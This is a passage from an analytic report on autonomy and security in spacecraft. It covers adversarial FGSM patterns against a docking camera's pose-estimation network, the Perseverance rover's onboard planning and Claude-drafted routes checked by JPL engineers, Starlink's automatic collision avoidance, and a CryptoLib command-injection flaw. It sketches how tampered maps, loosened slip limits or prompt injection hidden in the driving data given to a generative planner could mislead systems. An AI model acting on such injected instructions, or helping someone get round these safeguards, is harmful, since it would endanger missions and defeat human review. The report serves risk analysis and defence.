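Every attack that made the simulated chaser miss was digital. In orbit, such an attack would need a malicious program on the chaser, like the one in the Cornell simulation. Projecting light or painting a pattern onto the target would need no access to the chaser's software.

In one such test described in ESA's summary, the group calculated an FGSM pattern and projected it onto the model of Jason-1. The detector's success rate fell to 80% when the pattern passed through a real camera, a drop the summary attributes to factors such as lighting and the way the camera processes images. The summary doesn't report how far the projected pattern shifted the estimated pose, so it is unclear whether the pattern would have made a chaser miss.

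Using a projector to deceive a docking camera would be difficult in orbit. The attacker would need another spacecraft near the target, a good idea of the chaser's viewpoint, and a projector bright enough to show up in sunlight.

A painted pattern needs no equipment in orbit, but someone has to apply it before the target is launched. The most likely attacker may be the target's owner, who may not want anyone to inspect it. The group did not test paint, which would have to work at many distances, angles and light levels, whereas FGSM calculates new changes for every frame. The idea is plausible, though, since Wang and colleagues cite work in which physical patches seriously increased the errors of a camera-based navigation model outside the space field. *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation* presents a tool that shows which features of a target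 a network relies on. Engineers could use it to find fragile features, but it could also help an attacker with a copy of the network choose where to paint.

### When docking fails without an attacker

Even without an attack, the laboratory network's estimates were off by about 1.43 metres on average, more than the 1 metre that counted as a miss in the simulation. The laboratory pictures covered distances of 17 to 51 metres, and the error may be smaller at closer range. A one-metre shift caused by an attacker would be hard to tell from the network's normal errors.

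In the same project's simulated Mars landings, two detectors were 96% and 98% accurate when attacks continued until touchdown. Attacks that stopped after 30 steps left the lander in situations it had never encountered in training. The detectors then had to distinguish attacked pictures from unfamiliar ones, and their accuracy fell to 90% and 93%.

In *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations*, Eddy, Ward and colleagues (2026) measured how learned docking performs without an attacker. They simulated a capsule docking with the International Space Station, using two different controllers. One used a *world model*, a network that predicts what the capsule's sensors will register after a given action. This controller tried 128 possible sequences of actions in the model, combined them with more weight on the promising ones, flew the first few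 steps and planned again. The other controller had learned by trial and error which actions earned rewards, a method called reinforcement learning.

Eddy and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the spacecraft came within 1 metre of the port without touching the station. Across all eight ports, the world model succeeded in 53% of trials and reinforcement learning in 29%. At three ports that neither had trained on, the figures were 40% and 17%. When success also required a safe speed, angle and rate of rotation, reinforcement learning did better at the ports used in training, succeeding in 36% of trials compared with 13% for the world model.

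The world-model controller hit the station in 60% of trials at the unfamiliar ports. The reinforcement-learning controller hit it in 36%, a lower rate partly because it often flew off without attempting an approach. Both had position data accurate to about 5 centimetres, so better pose estimation would not have fixed these failures. Both are research prototypes, and Eddy and colleagues say the world model's planner had received little tuning.

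Such a high failure rate would make it very hard to recognise an attack from its result. Suppose an attacker interferes with one approach in 1,000 and always causes a collision. If the controller collides in 60% of its other approaches anyway, the probability that a given collision was an attack is

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.6) ≈ 0.17%.

If the controller otherwise collided only once in 10,000 approaches, the probability would be

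0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 91%.

Making a docking system more reliable therefore also makes attacks on it easier to notice.

Eddy and colleagues also tested whether the world model could flag something unexpected by comparing its predictions with what the camera recorded. It correctly classified 98% of 45 approaches, 20 of which included a second capsule absent from its training data. The sample is small, and they seem to have set the alarm threshold using the same 25 normal approaches they counted in the result. The second capsule was harmless, so this kind of alarm can't distinguish an attack from a parked spacecraft.

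The cause of the model's uncertainty may not matter much for the chaser's immediate response. Eddy and colleagues suggest making the approach more cautious as uncertainty rises, which is reasonable whether the cause is an attacker, glare or another visiting spacecraft. The cause matters more to the engineers who decide whether to try again, because they can wait for glare to pass, but an attacker may be ready for the next approach.

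## The Perseverance rover: AI planning under human review

A rover that can't trust its camera can stop, whereas a docking spacecraft still has to manoeuvre, if only to back away. NASA's Perseverance, a car-sized rover, has explored Jezero Crater on Mars since February 2021. CNBC used this kind of mission as its example when it reported Kaczmarek's warning about reduced oversight. The article mentioned AI that picks scientific targets, which is among the least dangerous things Perseverance does without waiting for instructions from Earth. The rover also steers around rocks and reschedules its daily activities. In December 2025 it drove two routes that a generative AI model on Earth had drafted, and people checked the plans before sending them.

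### What the rover decides on Mars

*Exploration on autopilot* (Stahl, 2025) describes software that every NASA rover since Opportunity has used to search its wide-angle pictures and choose spots to photograph in detail. The software can point an instrument, but it can't drive the rover or choose a rock to drill. People on Earth do both. If the software chooses badly, scientists get an uninteresting photograph, and an attacker who controlled it could probably achieve little more than that.

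Driving is riskier. Drivers on Earth set *waypoints*, where the rover takes up new instructions, and the rover finds its own way between them. It maps the ground from pairs of pictures, much as two eyes judge depth. *Perseverance smashes autonomous driving record on Mars* (2026) explains that the software then assesses about 1,700 possible paths, typically within six metres of the rover, and ranks them by factors such as travel time and roughness. It runs a slower check for collisions with the ground on only the best few. These calculations are geometric and use no learned model.

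The software may choose any path that avoids the "keep-out zones" people have marked and, on some drives, stays inside "keep-in zones". It must also respect limits on tilt and wheel slip. If it makes a mistake, the rover could hit a rock, tip over or get stuck. The older rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

Loupia (2026) reports in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* that Perseverance now makes almost all its journeys without direct human intervention. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the mission, also put the autonomous share above 90% in *Roving on the Edge*. But their breakdown of all driving up to December 2025 shows that the rover steered itself around obstacles for only 75% of the distance. For another 23%, it followed the path sent from Earth exactly, in a mode that ignores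 the onboard terrain analysis. The higher figure may include stretches where the software assessed the ground without steering.

The third task the rover handles autonomously is scheduling. Until October 2023, people fixed the time of each activity in advance and allowed generous margins, so the rover often sat idle. A program called On Board Planner now sets the times, using the actual battery charge, the amount of data stored and the progress of each activity. It reschedules when, for example, the rover wakes up or an activity fails or finishes early (JPL, 2025). It can also start and abort activities, and control when the rover sleeps and heats its equipment. People still supply the list of activities, so the planner can't add a new drive. They also mark each activity as mandatory or optional and set the minimum battery charge.

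The rover's planner, which its developers call AI, is similar to the one on Deep Space 1 and is not a learned model. According to JPL, development began in 2016 and the test campaign started two years before the planner went into use. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that the planner had executed more than 12,000 activities by December 2025. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) puts the gain in scientific productivity at more than 10%.

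A scheduling error would most likely make the rover miss some observations or leave its battery lower than intended. But JPL explains that the rover now enforces constraints that engineers used to check on the ground, and that it reads them from a file sent up with the plan. Anyone who could alter that file could therefore weaken a safeguard on the planner by changing the minimum battery charge.

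### Two drives planned by Claude

JPL used Claude, a family of AI models made by the American company Anthropic, to plan Perseverance's drives of 8 and 10 December 2025. Neither organisation names the version. The model received pictures from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on a Mars orbiter, and data on the slope of the ground. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route with waypoints. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

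Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving. The model then joined ten-metre segments into a path, critiqued and revised its work, and wrote the result in the command language JPL uses for its rovers.

Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this was to make sure the instructions were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also predicted the rover's positions and any hazards along the way. The number of variables doesn't show how well the simulation could find hazards, because a simulated drive can succeed even if the simulated terrain is wrong.

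People contributed more than the phrase "AI-planned" suggests. JPL writes that the model made the route without input from human route planners, but NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that the drivers determined the start of the second route from the rover's own pictures. They also changed the model's route where it passed between sand ripples. According to Anthropic, ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed the ripples more clearly. JPL claims that the model used the same imagery as human planners, but Anthropic's account is probably the accurate one because it is more specific and less flattering to its own product.

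Two successful drives are weak evidence of reliability. A planner that drew a bad route three times in ten would produce two good ones in a row about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). In August 2026, Loupia still described NASA as testing an AI tool for preparing routes, which suggests the method had not become routine.

### A hazard missing from the map

An orbital map can show smooth ground along a route where there is really a boulder or a patch of loose sand, even if nobody has made a gross error. The map that JPL sent to the rover in December 2025 has pixels 50 centimetres wide, so a rock half a metre across fills only one.

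| Check | What it relies on | Boulder | Loose sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's review of its own route | Orbital pictures and slopes | Passes | Passes |
| Human drivers | Orbital pictures, and the rover's pictures of nearby ground | Stopped if close to the start | May be stopped if close to the start |
| Simulation on Earth | The commands and a model of the ground | Probably passes | Probably passes |
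| Onboard hazard avoidance | The rover's own cameras | Stopped | Probably passes |
| Slip and tilt limits | The rover's measured motion and tilt | May stop the rover on contact | Stops the rover once it slips |

The entries for the simulation assume that it models distant ground from orbital data, which seems likely because the rover has not yet photographed that ground up close. If so, the boulder is a problem mainly when the drivers have switched off onboard hazard avoidance, as they did for almost a quarter of the distance driven. They are most likely to do this over ground they have inspected, which lowers the risk.

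Loose sand is harder to detect because it can have the same shape as firm ground. In the autumn of 2024, JPL's planners judged a slope called Summerland Trail easy to cross because it looked harmless and was only moderately steep, but it was very slippery. The rover's fault protection repeatedly cut drives short, and the team eventually got it up the hill by heading for ground where rocks poked through. The planners had mistaken hazardous ground for safe ground without using a generative model.

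The rover measures slip by comparing successive pictures to see how far it has really moved:

slip = 1 − (distance moved ÷ distance the wheels rolled).

At another site the slip exceeded 94%, so ten metres of wheel rotation moved the rover less than 60 centimetres. The check worked there, and the scientists gave up on the site.

People can also relax this last check. In late 2024 the rover crossed ground so featureless that the software couldn't match its pictures, and the resulting faults ended two drives. For the next drive, the planners disabled the standard response to such failures and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. This was reasonable because the ground was firm and, according to its design specifications, the rover could still free itself after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress. But an intruder with access to the command system could send the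 same instruction when the rover was on soft ground.

### When someone has altered the map

An attacker might create the false area by smoothing sand ripples out of the orbital picture before the planners received it. Both Claude and a human driver viewing that picture would see clear ground. The slope data might not reveal the ripples either, because mapmakers usually derive it from pairs of orbital pictures. If the simulation's terrain came from the same source, the simulation would miss them too. The checks would then all depend on the same data, as they did on Hitomi.

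The rover's own pictures and its measurements of tilt and slip don't depend on the map. An attacker would therefore gain most by erasing sand from the orbital picture, and little by erasing boulders, which the rover's cameras would find. Comparing the picture with an older copy would expose the change, but only if someone checks. HiRISE pictures are public, so independent copies exist.

Since February 2026 the rover has also used the orbital map on board, working out its position by comparing panoramic pictures with a stored copy (Kubiak, Maimone and colleagues, 2026). Previously it relied on people to correct the position error that builds up as it drives. On 2 February it took five pairs of pictures after a 159-metre drive and matched them to a HiRISE map. The calculation runs on a commercial processor whose memory has at least 46 unreliable bits, so the software repeats it and accepts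 a position only if two answers agree, normally to within ten centimetres. On 2 February the first attempt failed a memory check and the next two gave identical results.

This protects well against faulty memory, but both runs use the same map, so a false map could give the same wrong position twice. Suppose someone shifted the rover's copy by 20 metres and left the planners' copy alone. The rover would misjudge its position by 20 metres. If the shift ran across a keep-in zone 30 metres wide, the zone would cover only 10 metres of the width the planners had approved. A jump that large might stand out against the rover's own record of its drive, so a careful attacker would choose a smaller shift.

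Shifting both copies equally would do much less, because the zones would move with the map and the errors would cancel out. Comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the two copies before a drive would catch the more dangerous case, in which only one copy is shifted. It would miss ripples that someone erased from the map before either copy was made.

No such attack on Perseverance is publicly known. Weber and Franke, in *Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis*, consider a compromised insider the most likely source of both poisoned mission data and manipulated inputs to planning tools, since recruiting someone with access is usually easier than breaking in. They also list *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a generative model reads. An attacker could, for example, hide them in the driving experience that JPL gave Claude. Human drivers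 would be more likely to catch that attack than a false map, because they could compare the strange route with accurate images of the ground.

### A parked rover and a falling one

On 10 December 2025 Mars was about 362 million kilometres away, so a signal took 20 minutes each way. The rover covered 246 metres in two and a half hours, or about 98 metres an hour. During one exchange of signals it could travel

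98 × 40 ÷ 60 ≈ 65 metres.

Even if engineers had watched live and responded instantly, the rover would have driven another 65 metres before their correction arrived. In practice, they see the results only after the drive. Engineers therefore have to review a drive before uploading it, and rely on the rover's own limits once it is under way.

Once the rover stops, though, people have plenty of time. JPL suspended Perseverance's operations for twelve days when wildfires closed the lab on 8 January 2025, and the mission then resumed. The rover runs on heat from decaying plutonium, so it doesn't depend on sunlight during a pause. The response time was several days, but it was still shorter than the time to harm. This put Perseverance in a much stronger position than Hitomi, even though Hitomi was only a few hundred kilometres from Earth.

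This advantage applies only once the rover has stopped. A moving rover can dig itself into sand within one drive, so an attacker would want to keep it moving, for instance by loosening its slip limit. Stopping on a slope or with the drill in a rock may also be awkward. But for most faults on flat ground, stopping is safe and has little downside, and the software can do it without determining whether the cause is an accident or an attack.

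A spacecraft can't enter a safe mode and wait during a landing. Once Perseverance's landing system had located itself on its orbital map, it picked a reachable spot that people had marked as safe beforehand. It had no sensor for finding rocks on the way down, so its onboard checks would not have detected a boulder field wrongly marked as safe.

People had years to examine the landing map, whereas the rover's drivers often have to prepare and review a route within a day. Landing and driving both rely on review beforehand, but only the rover gets a second chance if that review fails. It therefore makes sense to give a rover's software more freedom than a lander's, and to put far more effort into protecting and independently checking a lander's map.

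### Whether faster planning weakens the review

JPL's engineers estimate that Claude could halve route-planning time, according to Anthropic. Anthropic expects the time saved to go into more drives, data and analysis. Review would improve if the engineers spent it on checking instead. Neither organisation has published figures comparing how many errors reviewers catch in AI-drafted and human-drafted routes, so the evidence on how well review works is indirect.

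Multi-day planning had already put human review under time pressure before a generative model planned any of Perseverance's drives. In early 2022 the team began sending the rover routes for several Martian days at once. Verma, a JPL roboticist, explained that for a three-day drive the team had to create and evaluate three times as many path segments, and still write and review all the commands in a single planning day. Perseverance's longest drive without human review is about 700 metres, according to ScienceAlert.

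The team has also shrunk. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people, or 53.2% of the team, left between September 2024 and December 2025, which implies a starting size of 47. JPL replaced only 40% of them, or ten people, which would leave 32. Engineers had not finished testing all the features of new driving software when it went into use in August 2025, partly because the test rover on Earth was missing some of its motors. JPL kept the untested features switched off where it could. This is evidence that the team was strained but still applied its rules, not that reviewers approved plans without properly checking them.

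Human reviewers sometimes find a problem and still approve the plan because there is enough to gain. In March 2025 the drill operators saw that a rock was more uneven than their guidelines allowed, but went ahead because the scientists badly wanted it. The drill slipped and the operation failed. The team judged that such slips rarely endanger the hardware, so the risk was reasonable.

Longer routes may weaken review even if the reviewers are just as careful. Verma hopes that generative AI will help rovers make kilometre-scale drives with less work for operators. If the drivers can judge the first 40 metres (an assumed figure) from the rover's pictures, they can check 16% of a 246-metre route this way, but only 4% of a kilometre. For the rest, they rely on the same orbital map as the model whose work they are checking. The rover could stop halfway and send new pictures, but it would then have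 to wait for another plan, and avoiding that wait is the main reason for driving a kilometre at a time.

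## Starlink: automatic collision avoidance across thousands of satellites

Perseverance's planners can spend a working day on a single drive. If people at SpaceX, the American company behind the Starlink internet service, reviewed every change of course, they would have to approve one every 76 seconds. The difficulty is the number of satellites rather than their distance, since they fly about 500 kilometres up and a signal from directly below reaches them in about two thousandths of a second. Onboard software therefore determines when a satellite should avoid another object, and people supervise the system rather than each manoeuvre.

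### From a tracking message to a burn

*Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (2023), by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, including engineers from NASA and SpaceX, is the fullest public account of the process. Each satellite works out its own position and plans its path, and SpaceX publishes the predicted path. Every eight hours, a US Space Force squadron compares these paths with its catalogue of other satellites and debris. It sends SpaceX a message about each object that will come near a satellite, giving the object's expected position and the uncertainty. SpaceX relays these messages to the satellite. They cover a wide zone around its path, so they also include objects it might meet if it changed course.

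About every ten minutes, the satellite recalculates its path for the next 48 hours and checks it against the messages. If the probability of a collision is too high, the software tries other paths until it finds a safe one. The thrusters typically fire within about five hours of the final plan, and the satellite reports its new path to the ground so that other operators can see it.

Hejduk and colleagues describe a planner that uses orbital mechanics and a fixed threshold, not a learned model. SpaceX told the US regulator, the FCC, that the satellites plan avoidance manoeuvres "without human input", according to the news site Tesmanian. People still oversee the system and are on call to answer other operators.

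In its report to the FCC of 1 July 2026, SpaceX (2026) gives Starlink's threshold for manoeuvring as a collision probability of 3 in 10 million. The usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000, about 330 times higher. The calculated probability depends on both the distance between two objects and the uncertainty in their positions. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) infers from the number of manoeuvres that Starlink satellites act at a predicted distance of roughly 665 to 788 metres. It also calculates that two satellites passing 200 metres apart would have practically no chance of colliding if the uncertainty in their relative position were only 20 metres. Most manoeuvres are therefore a response to uncertainty, and few prevent a collision that would otherwise have happened.

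SpaceX can afford such caution because a very small burn is enough if it comes early. A forward burn puts the satellite into a slightly higher orbit, which takes longer to complete, so the satellite gradually falls behind the place where it would have been. Over several orbits,

displacement along the orbit ≈ 3 × change in speed × time.

A change of 1 centimetre per second, left for 12 hours (43,200 seconds), gives

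3 × 0.01 × 43,200 ≈ 1,300 metres.

With one hour's warning, the same burn would move the satellite only about 100 metres. Human operators tend to wait anyway, because predictions improve as the encounter approaches. According to *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026), this often leaves them only a few hours for final analysis, approval and upload. Onboard software needs much less time for those steps, so it can use later data and still make a small burn.

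### More than a thousand manoeuvres a day

SpaceX reports its manoeuvres to the FCC every six months. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) gives the two earliest figures in the table, and de Selding's *SpaceX* gives the third.

| Six months to the end of | Manoeuvres | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 | 277 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 | 793 |
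| November 2025 | 148,696 | 813 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 | 1,138 |

In the latest period, first-generation satellites averaged 36 manoeuvres a year each and second-generation satellites averaged 46, which implies a fleet of about 9,800. By October 2026, SpaceX was operating more than 11,000 satellites, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026).

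The manoeuvre counts in the table are a poor measure of how much more dangerous orbit has become. De Selding, in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, points out that SpaceX also lowered its threshold for manoeuvring, which raises the count even if traffic stays the same. The counts do seem believable. *Starlink Constellation* (2026), a study of Starlink's orbits, found about 197 avoidance manoeuvres a day in five groups of orbits, compared with SpaceX's reported figure of roughly 275 a day for the whole fleet over a comparable period.

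Suppose an analyst needed half an hour to review each manoeuvre. At the latest rate, the work would occupy

1,138 × 0.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 71 analysts a day,

or about 118 employees if each works 220 days a year. SpaceX could afford that. But the analysts would spend their days approving manoeuvres that almost never mattered, since a warning that just meets the threshold would lead to a collision once in 3.3 million cases. It is hard to believe that they would keep reading carefully.

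The European Space Agency averages about one avoidance manoeuvre per satellite a year. At that rate, Starlink's 9,800 satellites would make 27 a day, and a small team could review them all. Human review is therefore impractical partly because SpaceX chose such a cautious threshold for manoeuvring. A compromise would be to let the software handle routine cases and send people only the few with a high probability of collision. *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations* describes how SpaceX already plans paths that stay well away from crewed stations and has an operations team monitor possible close approaches.

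### The data the satellites trust

A satellite can't avoid an object it has no data on. SpaceX lists 22 events in the six months to May 2026 in which a satellite failed to reduce the collision risk as intended, about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres. None ended in a collision. SpaceX attributes all of them to late, missing or inconsistent outside data, and none to an attack. The last column of the table is conjecture.

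| Data | Documented failures | What false data might do |
|---|---|---|
| Radar tracking, mostly of uncontrolled objects | 12, of which 5 involved one hard-to-track object | Hide a real danger or invent one |
| First positions of newly launched satellites | 5, of which 3 followed one Chinese launch | Hide a new arrival |
| Paths published by other operators | 2, one with an inaccurate path and one with none | Make a satellite dodge a path nobody is flying, or ignore the real one |
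| Space-Track.org, the website that delivers the warnings | 3, during an outage | Delay or alter warnings for many satellites at once |
| GPS signals for the satellite's own position | None listed | Shift the satellite's whole predicted path |

An attacker would find it difficult to waste the fleet's fuel with an invented object. Starlink satellites made 1,809 manoeuvres in six months to avoid one Chinese satellite, more than for any other object. An invented object that caused as many would add less than 1% to the fleet's total, or one manoeuvre for every five satellites. *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a fuel budget of about 350 manoeuvres for each satellite.

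Chen and colleagues also found that one false object could do more damage by setting off a chain of manoeuvres. When a satellite speeds up or slows down to avoid something, it moves closer to a neighbour, which may then have to move as well. In June 2023, a NASA satellite came near a Starlink satellite and set off a chain of manoeuvres with 22 steps. The longest chain they found had 41 additional manoeuvres. Even if each of the 1,809 manoeuvres had set off 41 more, the fleet would have made only about eight extra manoeuvres per satellite. That would strain the fleet but not cripple it, and somebody would surely notice. SpaceX has changed its threshold since 2023, so chains may now be longer or shorter.

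A single needless manoeuvre usually does little harm, because the satellite checks its new path against the other messages before firing. A missed manoeuvre is more serious, but hiding an object leads to a collision only if the object is about to hit something, which is rare. An attacker would have to find such a case and suppress the warning until it was too late to manoeuvre.

SpaceX already receives bad data by accident. Some operators have published paths that dip into the atmosphere for satellites in stable circular orbits. Software can easily reject those, but an error as believable as the one in DART's speed measurement is much harder to catch.

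A second source of data helps, as it would have on DART and Hitomi. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes a tracking system that spots passing objects with nearly 30,000 star trackers on the company's satellites and reports possible collisions within minutes instead of hours. *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (McGee, 2026) reports that SpaceX opened the system to outside operators on 25 August 2026. If many operators come to rely on Stargaze, an error in it could mislead several fleets at once.

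### Close approaches without notice

SpaceX uses an encounter in late 2025 to argue for automation. Another operator's satellite was due to pass a Starlink satellite at about 9,000 metres. Five hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred without notice, cutting the expected distance to about 60 metres. Stargaze detected the change, and within an hour the Starlink satellite had planned an avoidance manoeuvre. SpaceX says the avoidance manoeuvre might have failed if it had required human approval.

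That seems doubtful in this case. About four hours remained, and a burn of 1 centimetre per second would still have moved the satellite some 430 metres in that time. Someone on call could have approved the burn. The argument is much stronger if many such cases arrive together, which may happen. WFTV reports that, over six months, SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches that came within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre. Starlink met about 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026, and only about half of their operators shared their paths.

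These figures come from SpaceX, which wants its competitors to disclose more, and the other parties sometimes give a different account. SpaceX reported an unannounced manoeuvre by a spacecraft of the Japanese company Astroscale. Astroscale replied that it had given notice and followed Japanese guidelines, according to TechRider's *Starlink a evitat peste 300.000 de coliziuni ale sateliților în 2025*. In late 2021 China complained to the United Nations about two incidents involving Starlink satellites and its space station, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). SpaceX has also made mistakes. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) describes how a European satellite had to move out of the way of a Starlink satellite in 2019 because a bug in SpaceX's alert system had hidden the rising risk.

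On 10 December 2025, a newly launched Chinese satellite passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite, according to Bug's *SpaceX-ov Starlink izbjegao je 300.000 sudara sa satelitima u 2025*. SpaceX's list of failures includes three events involving payloads from a Chinese rocket launched that day, so this close pass was probably one of them.

Hejduk and colleagues explain that when two fleets both automate collision avoidance, each might plan a manoeuvre before it learns of the other's plan, and their satellites could then move into each other. The danger is real, although the paper's comparison to the 2009 collision between an Iridium communications satellite and the Russian Cosmos 2251 is misleading, because Cosmos 2251 had been dead for years and could not have manoeuvred. Operators can avoid the problem by agreeing in advance who moves. Under an agreement with NASA, SpaceX makes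 all the avoidance manoeuvres, while NASA announces its own plans at least 24 hours ahead and sticks to them. NASA has since tested automatic coordination between Starlink and its own four Starling satellites, which also manoeuvre autonomously.

An attacker could exploit such an agreement by making one satellite violate it. The attacker would need to control the satellite or its published path, and the other fleet could still respond if it detected the violation in time.

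### One flaw, thousands of satellites

SpaceX builds and launches Starlink satellites in batches, with the same hardware, software and manoeuvring rules. A flaw in one is therefore likely to exist in thousands, and a bad update could reach all of them before anyone noticed. Updates can also deliver repairs across the fleet. After a suspected hardware failure in March 2026, SpaceX sent software updates to its satellites to prevent further cases and removed the sensitive components from future designs. Installing each update on a few satellites first would keep most of the benefit of fleet-wide repairs and reduce the risk from a bad update, provided the fault appeared during the trial.

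On 24 July 2025, Starlink's internet service failed around the world for about two and a half hours. Malik's *Starlink suffers rare global outage as software failure disrupts services worldwide* cites measurements by the monitoring group NetBlocks showing that traffic fell to 16% of its normal level. Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice-president, blamed "key internal software services that operate the core network". ThousandEyes' *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025) found that connections returned gradually and without a regional pattern, which fits Nicolls's explanation better than an equipment failure in one place. Pakistan Today's *Elon Musk's Starlink network suffers rare global outage* (2025) mentions speculation about a bad update or a cyberattack, but the public evidence does not specifically support either.

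The outage is good evidence that a shared software fault can interrupt service everywhere at once, but not that such a fault can stop collision avoidance. Engadget's *Starlink outage* (2025) distinguishes the failure from any problem with the satellites themselves. A satellite that plans on board could also keep using the warnings it already has while it receives nothing from the ground, so autonomy probably makes the fleet safer in this kind of failure.

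Thiele and colleagues have estimated how long low Earth orbit could go without any manoeuvres. Their CRASH Clock gives the average time until two objects come close enough that they might collide, if every operator stopped manoeuvring and lost control of which way its satellites face. For two satellites, "close enough" means 10 metres. The clock stood at 164 days in 2018, 5.5 days in June 2025 and 2.5 days in May 2026. If encounters happen at random, the chance of at least one within a time t is

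1 − e^(−t ÷ clock).

At the 2026 value, a failure as long as the Starlink outage would carry a risk of about 4%, and a day-long failure would carry a risk of about 33%.

These figures are chances of a possible collision. When Thiele and colleagues used a stricter distance of 4.8 metres for two satellites, the clock's 2025 value rose from 5.5 days to 23. If the 2026 value rose in the same proportion, the risk over one day would be about 9%. They also assume that satellites are spread randomly within each layer of orbit, although a simulation with the actual orbits agreed with their encounter rates to within a factor of two. A fleet-wide failure would therefore probably take days to cause harm. SpaceX restored its network far faster than that in 2025, but nobody is known to have been working against the repair.

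### The forecast from CR14

In March 2026, the Estonian centre CR14 forecast AI-led havoc in orbit within two years. Kristjan Keskküla, who heads its space cyber range, worries that attackers could take over satellites and steer them into others. "You only need to affect one satellite's actions to cause problems," he says in *An AI cyberattack could trigger a satellite apocalypse*. CR14 has relevant experience from practising such attacks on virtual copies of satellites, but Keskküla gives no probability, and an exercise can't show how likely anyone is to succeed against a working fleet.

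The forecast is most convincing about how attackers prepare. Andrzej Olchawa, a space security engineer at VisionSpace, explains in the same article that interpreting a spacecraft's telemetry and commands used to require studying thousands of technical pages, and that a language model can now do much of this work. AI can also find software flaws faster. In 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft revealed that the Russian hacking group Fancy Bear had used language models to research satellite communications and radar.

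To gain access, attackers would then have to break into a control centre, obtain valid keys or get malicious software on board. The satellite would also need working thrusters and enough fuel. Keskküla points out that many older satellites have no cyber protection. Those may be the easiest to break into, but some can't manoeuvre at all.

Hitting another satellite on purpose would also be hard. Two satellites in low orbit typically meet at about 10 kilometres per second. If they must come within 10 metres of each other to collide, they have to reach the crossing point within about a thousandth of a second of each other. Air drag varies unpredictably, and one study that Thiele and colleagues cite found errors of up to 40 kilometres in estimated positions just after a manoeuvre. The target might also move. To a Starlink satellite, the hijacked one would look like the satellite that approached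 unannounced in late 2025. One satellite could cause problems, as Keskküla says, but a burst of avoidance manoeuvres is much more likely than a collision.

An attacker who disabled collision avoidance across all of Starlink could cause collisions without steering any satellite at a target. The attacker would need deep access to SpaceX's systems and would have to keep the company's engineers locked out for days. Such an attack is conceivable and would be far more dangerous than the capture of one satellite, but there is no public evidence that anyone has come close to carrying one out.

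The article's "apocalypse" also depends on what happens after the first collision. In a collision chain, often called *Kessler syndrome*, fragments cause further collisions and create debris faster than air drag can remove it. Thiele and colleagues cite research suggesting that Starlink's main altitude, about 550 kilometres, is already crowded enough for such a chain, but they write that it would take decades to centuries to develop. They compare a major collision to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill rather than a Hollywood-style end to space operations. Satellites could keep working, with a higher risk of damage.

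An accidental collision may well happen before one caused by an attack. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks Starlink is heading towards a collision involving one of its working satellites. How long the debris would stay in orbit depends heavily on altitude. Fragments from a Chinese weapon test in 2007 and the Iridium collision still make up much of the debris around 800 kilometres, whereas SpaceX expects a dead Starlink satellite at 462 kilometres to fall out of orbit in about ten months. Three weeks after the close pass in December 2025, the company announced that it would lower more than 4,000 satellites from about 550 kilometres to 480, where most debris from an accident or an attack would fall out of orbit sooner.

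## The CryptoLib flaw: repairing software after launch

SpaceX's software updates after the suspected failure of March 2026 appear to contradict the common claim that nobody can repair a spacecraft after launch. In September 2025, an AI tool found a flaw in CryptoLib, a NASA program that protects the link between spacecraft and the ground. The flaw had gone unnoticed for three years, and a news report warned that hackers could have used it to take over Mars rovers. NASA released a fix within days, but this doesn't show that spacecraft can be repaired after launch, because the faulty code almost certainly ran on the ground.

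### What CryptoLib does

CryptoLib lets a spacecraft verify cryptographically that a telecommand came from its operator. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the contents of each message, and attaches the code. The receiver has the same key, repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. Each message also carries a running number, so the receiver can reject a valid command that an attacker has recorded and sent again. CryptoLib can also encrypt messages and protect telemetry.

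According to NASA's *CryptoLib* documentation, the agency first wrote the library for spacecraft running cFS, the flight software framework used in the Cornell simulations, and later extended it to other spacecraft and to ground systems. The library can therefore run at both ends of the link, but a flaw may matter at only one of them.

Some control centres keep their keys on a central server, and CryptoLib has to log in before it can use them. The three-year-old flaw was in this login code, not in the code that checks telecommands. For one kind of login, CryptoLib inserted a username and a file location from its settings into a line of text, which the operating system then ran as a command. Operating systems read certain punctuation marks as the end of one command and the start of another, so anyone who could put those marks into the username could make the computer run a command of their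 own. This type of flaw is called *command injection*. The corrected version passes the username as plain data and rejects suspicious characters.

### How dangerous was it?

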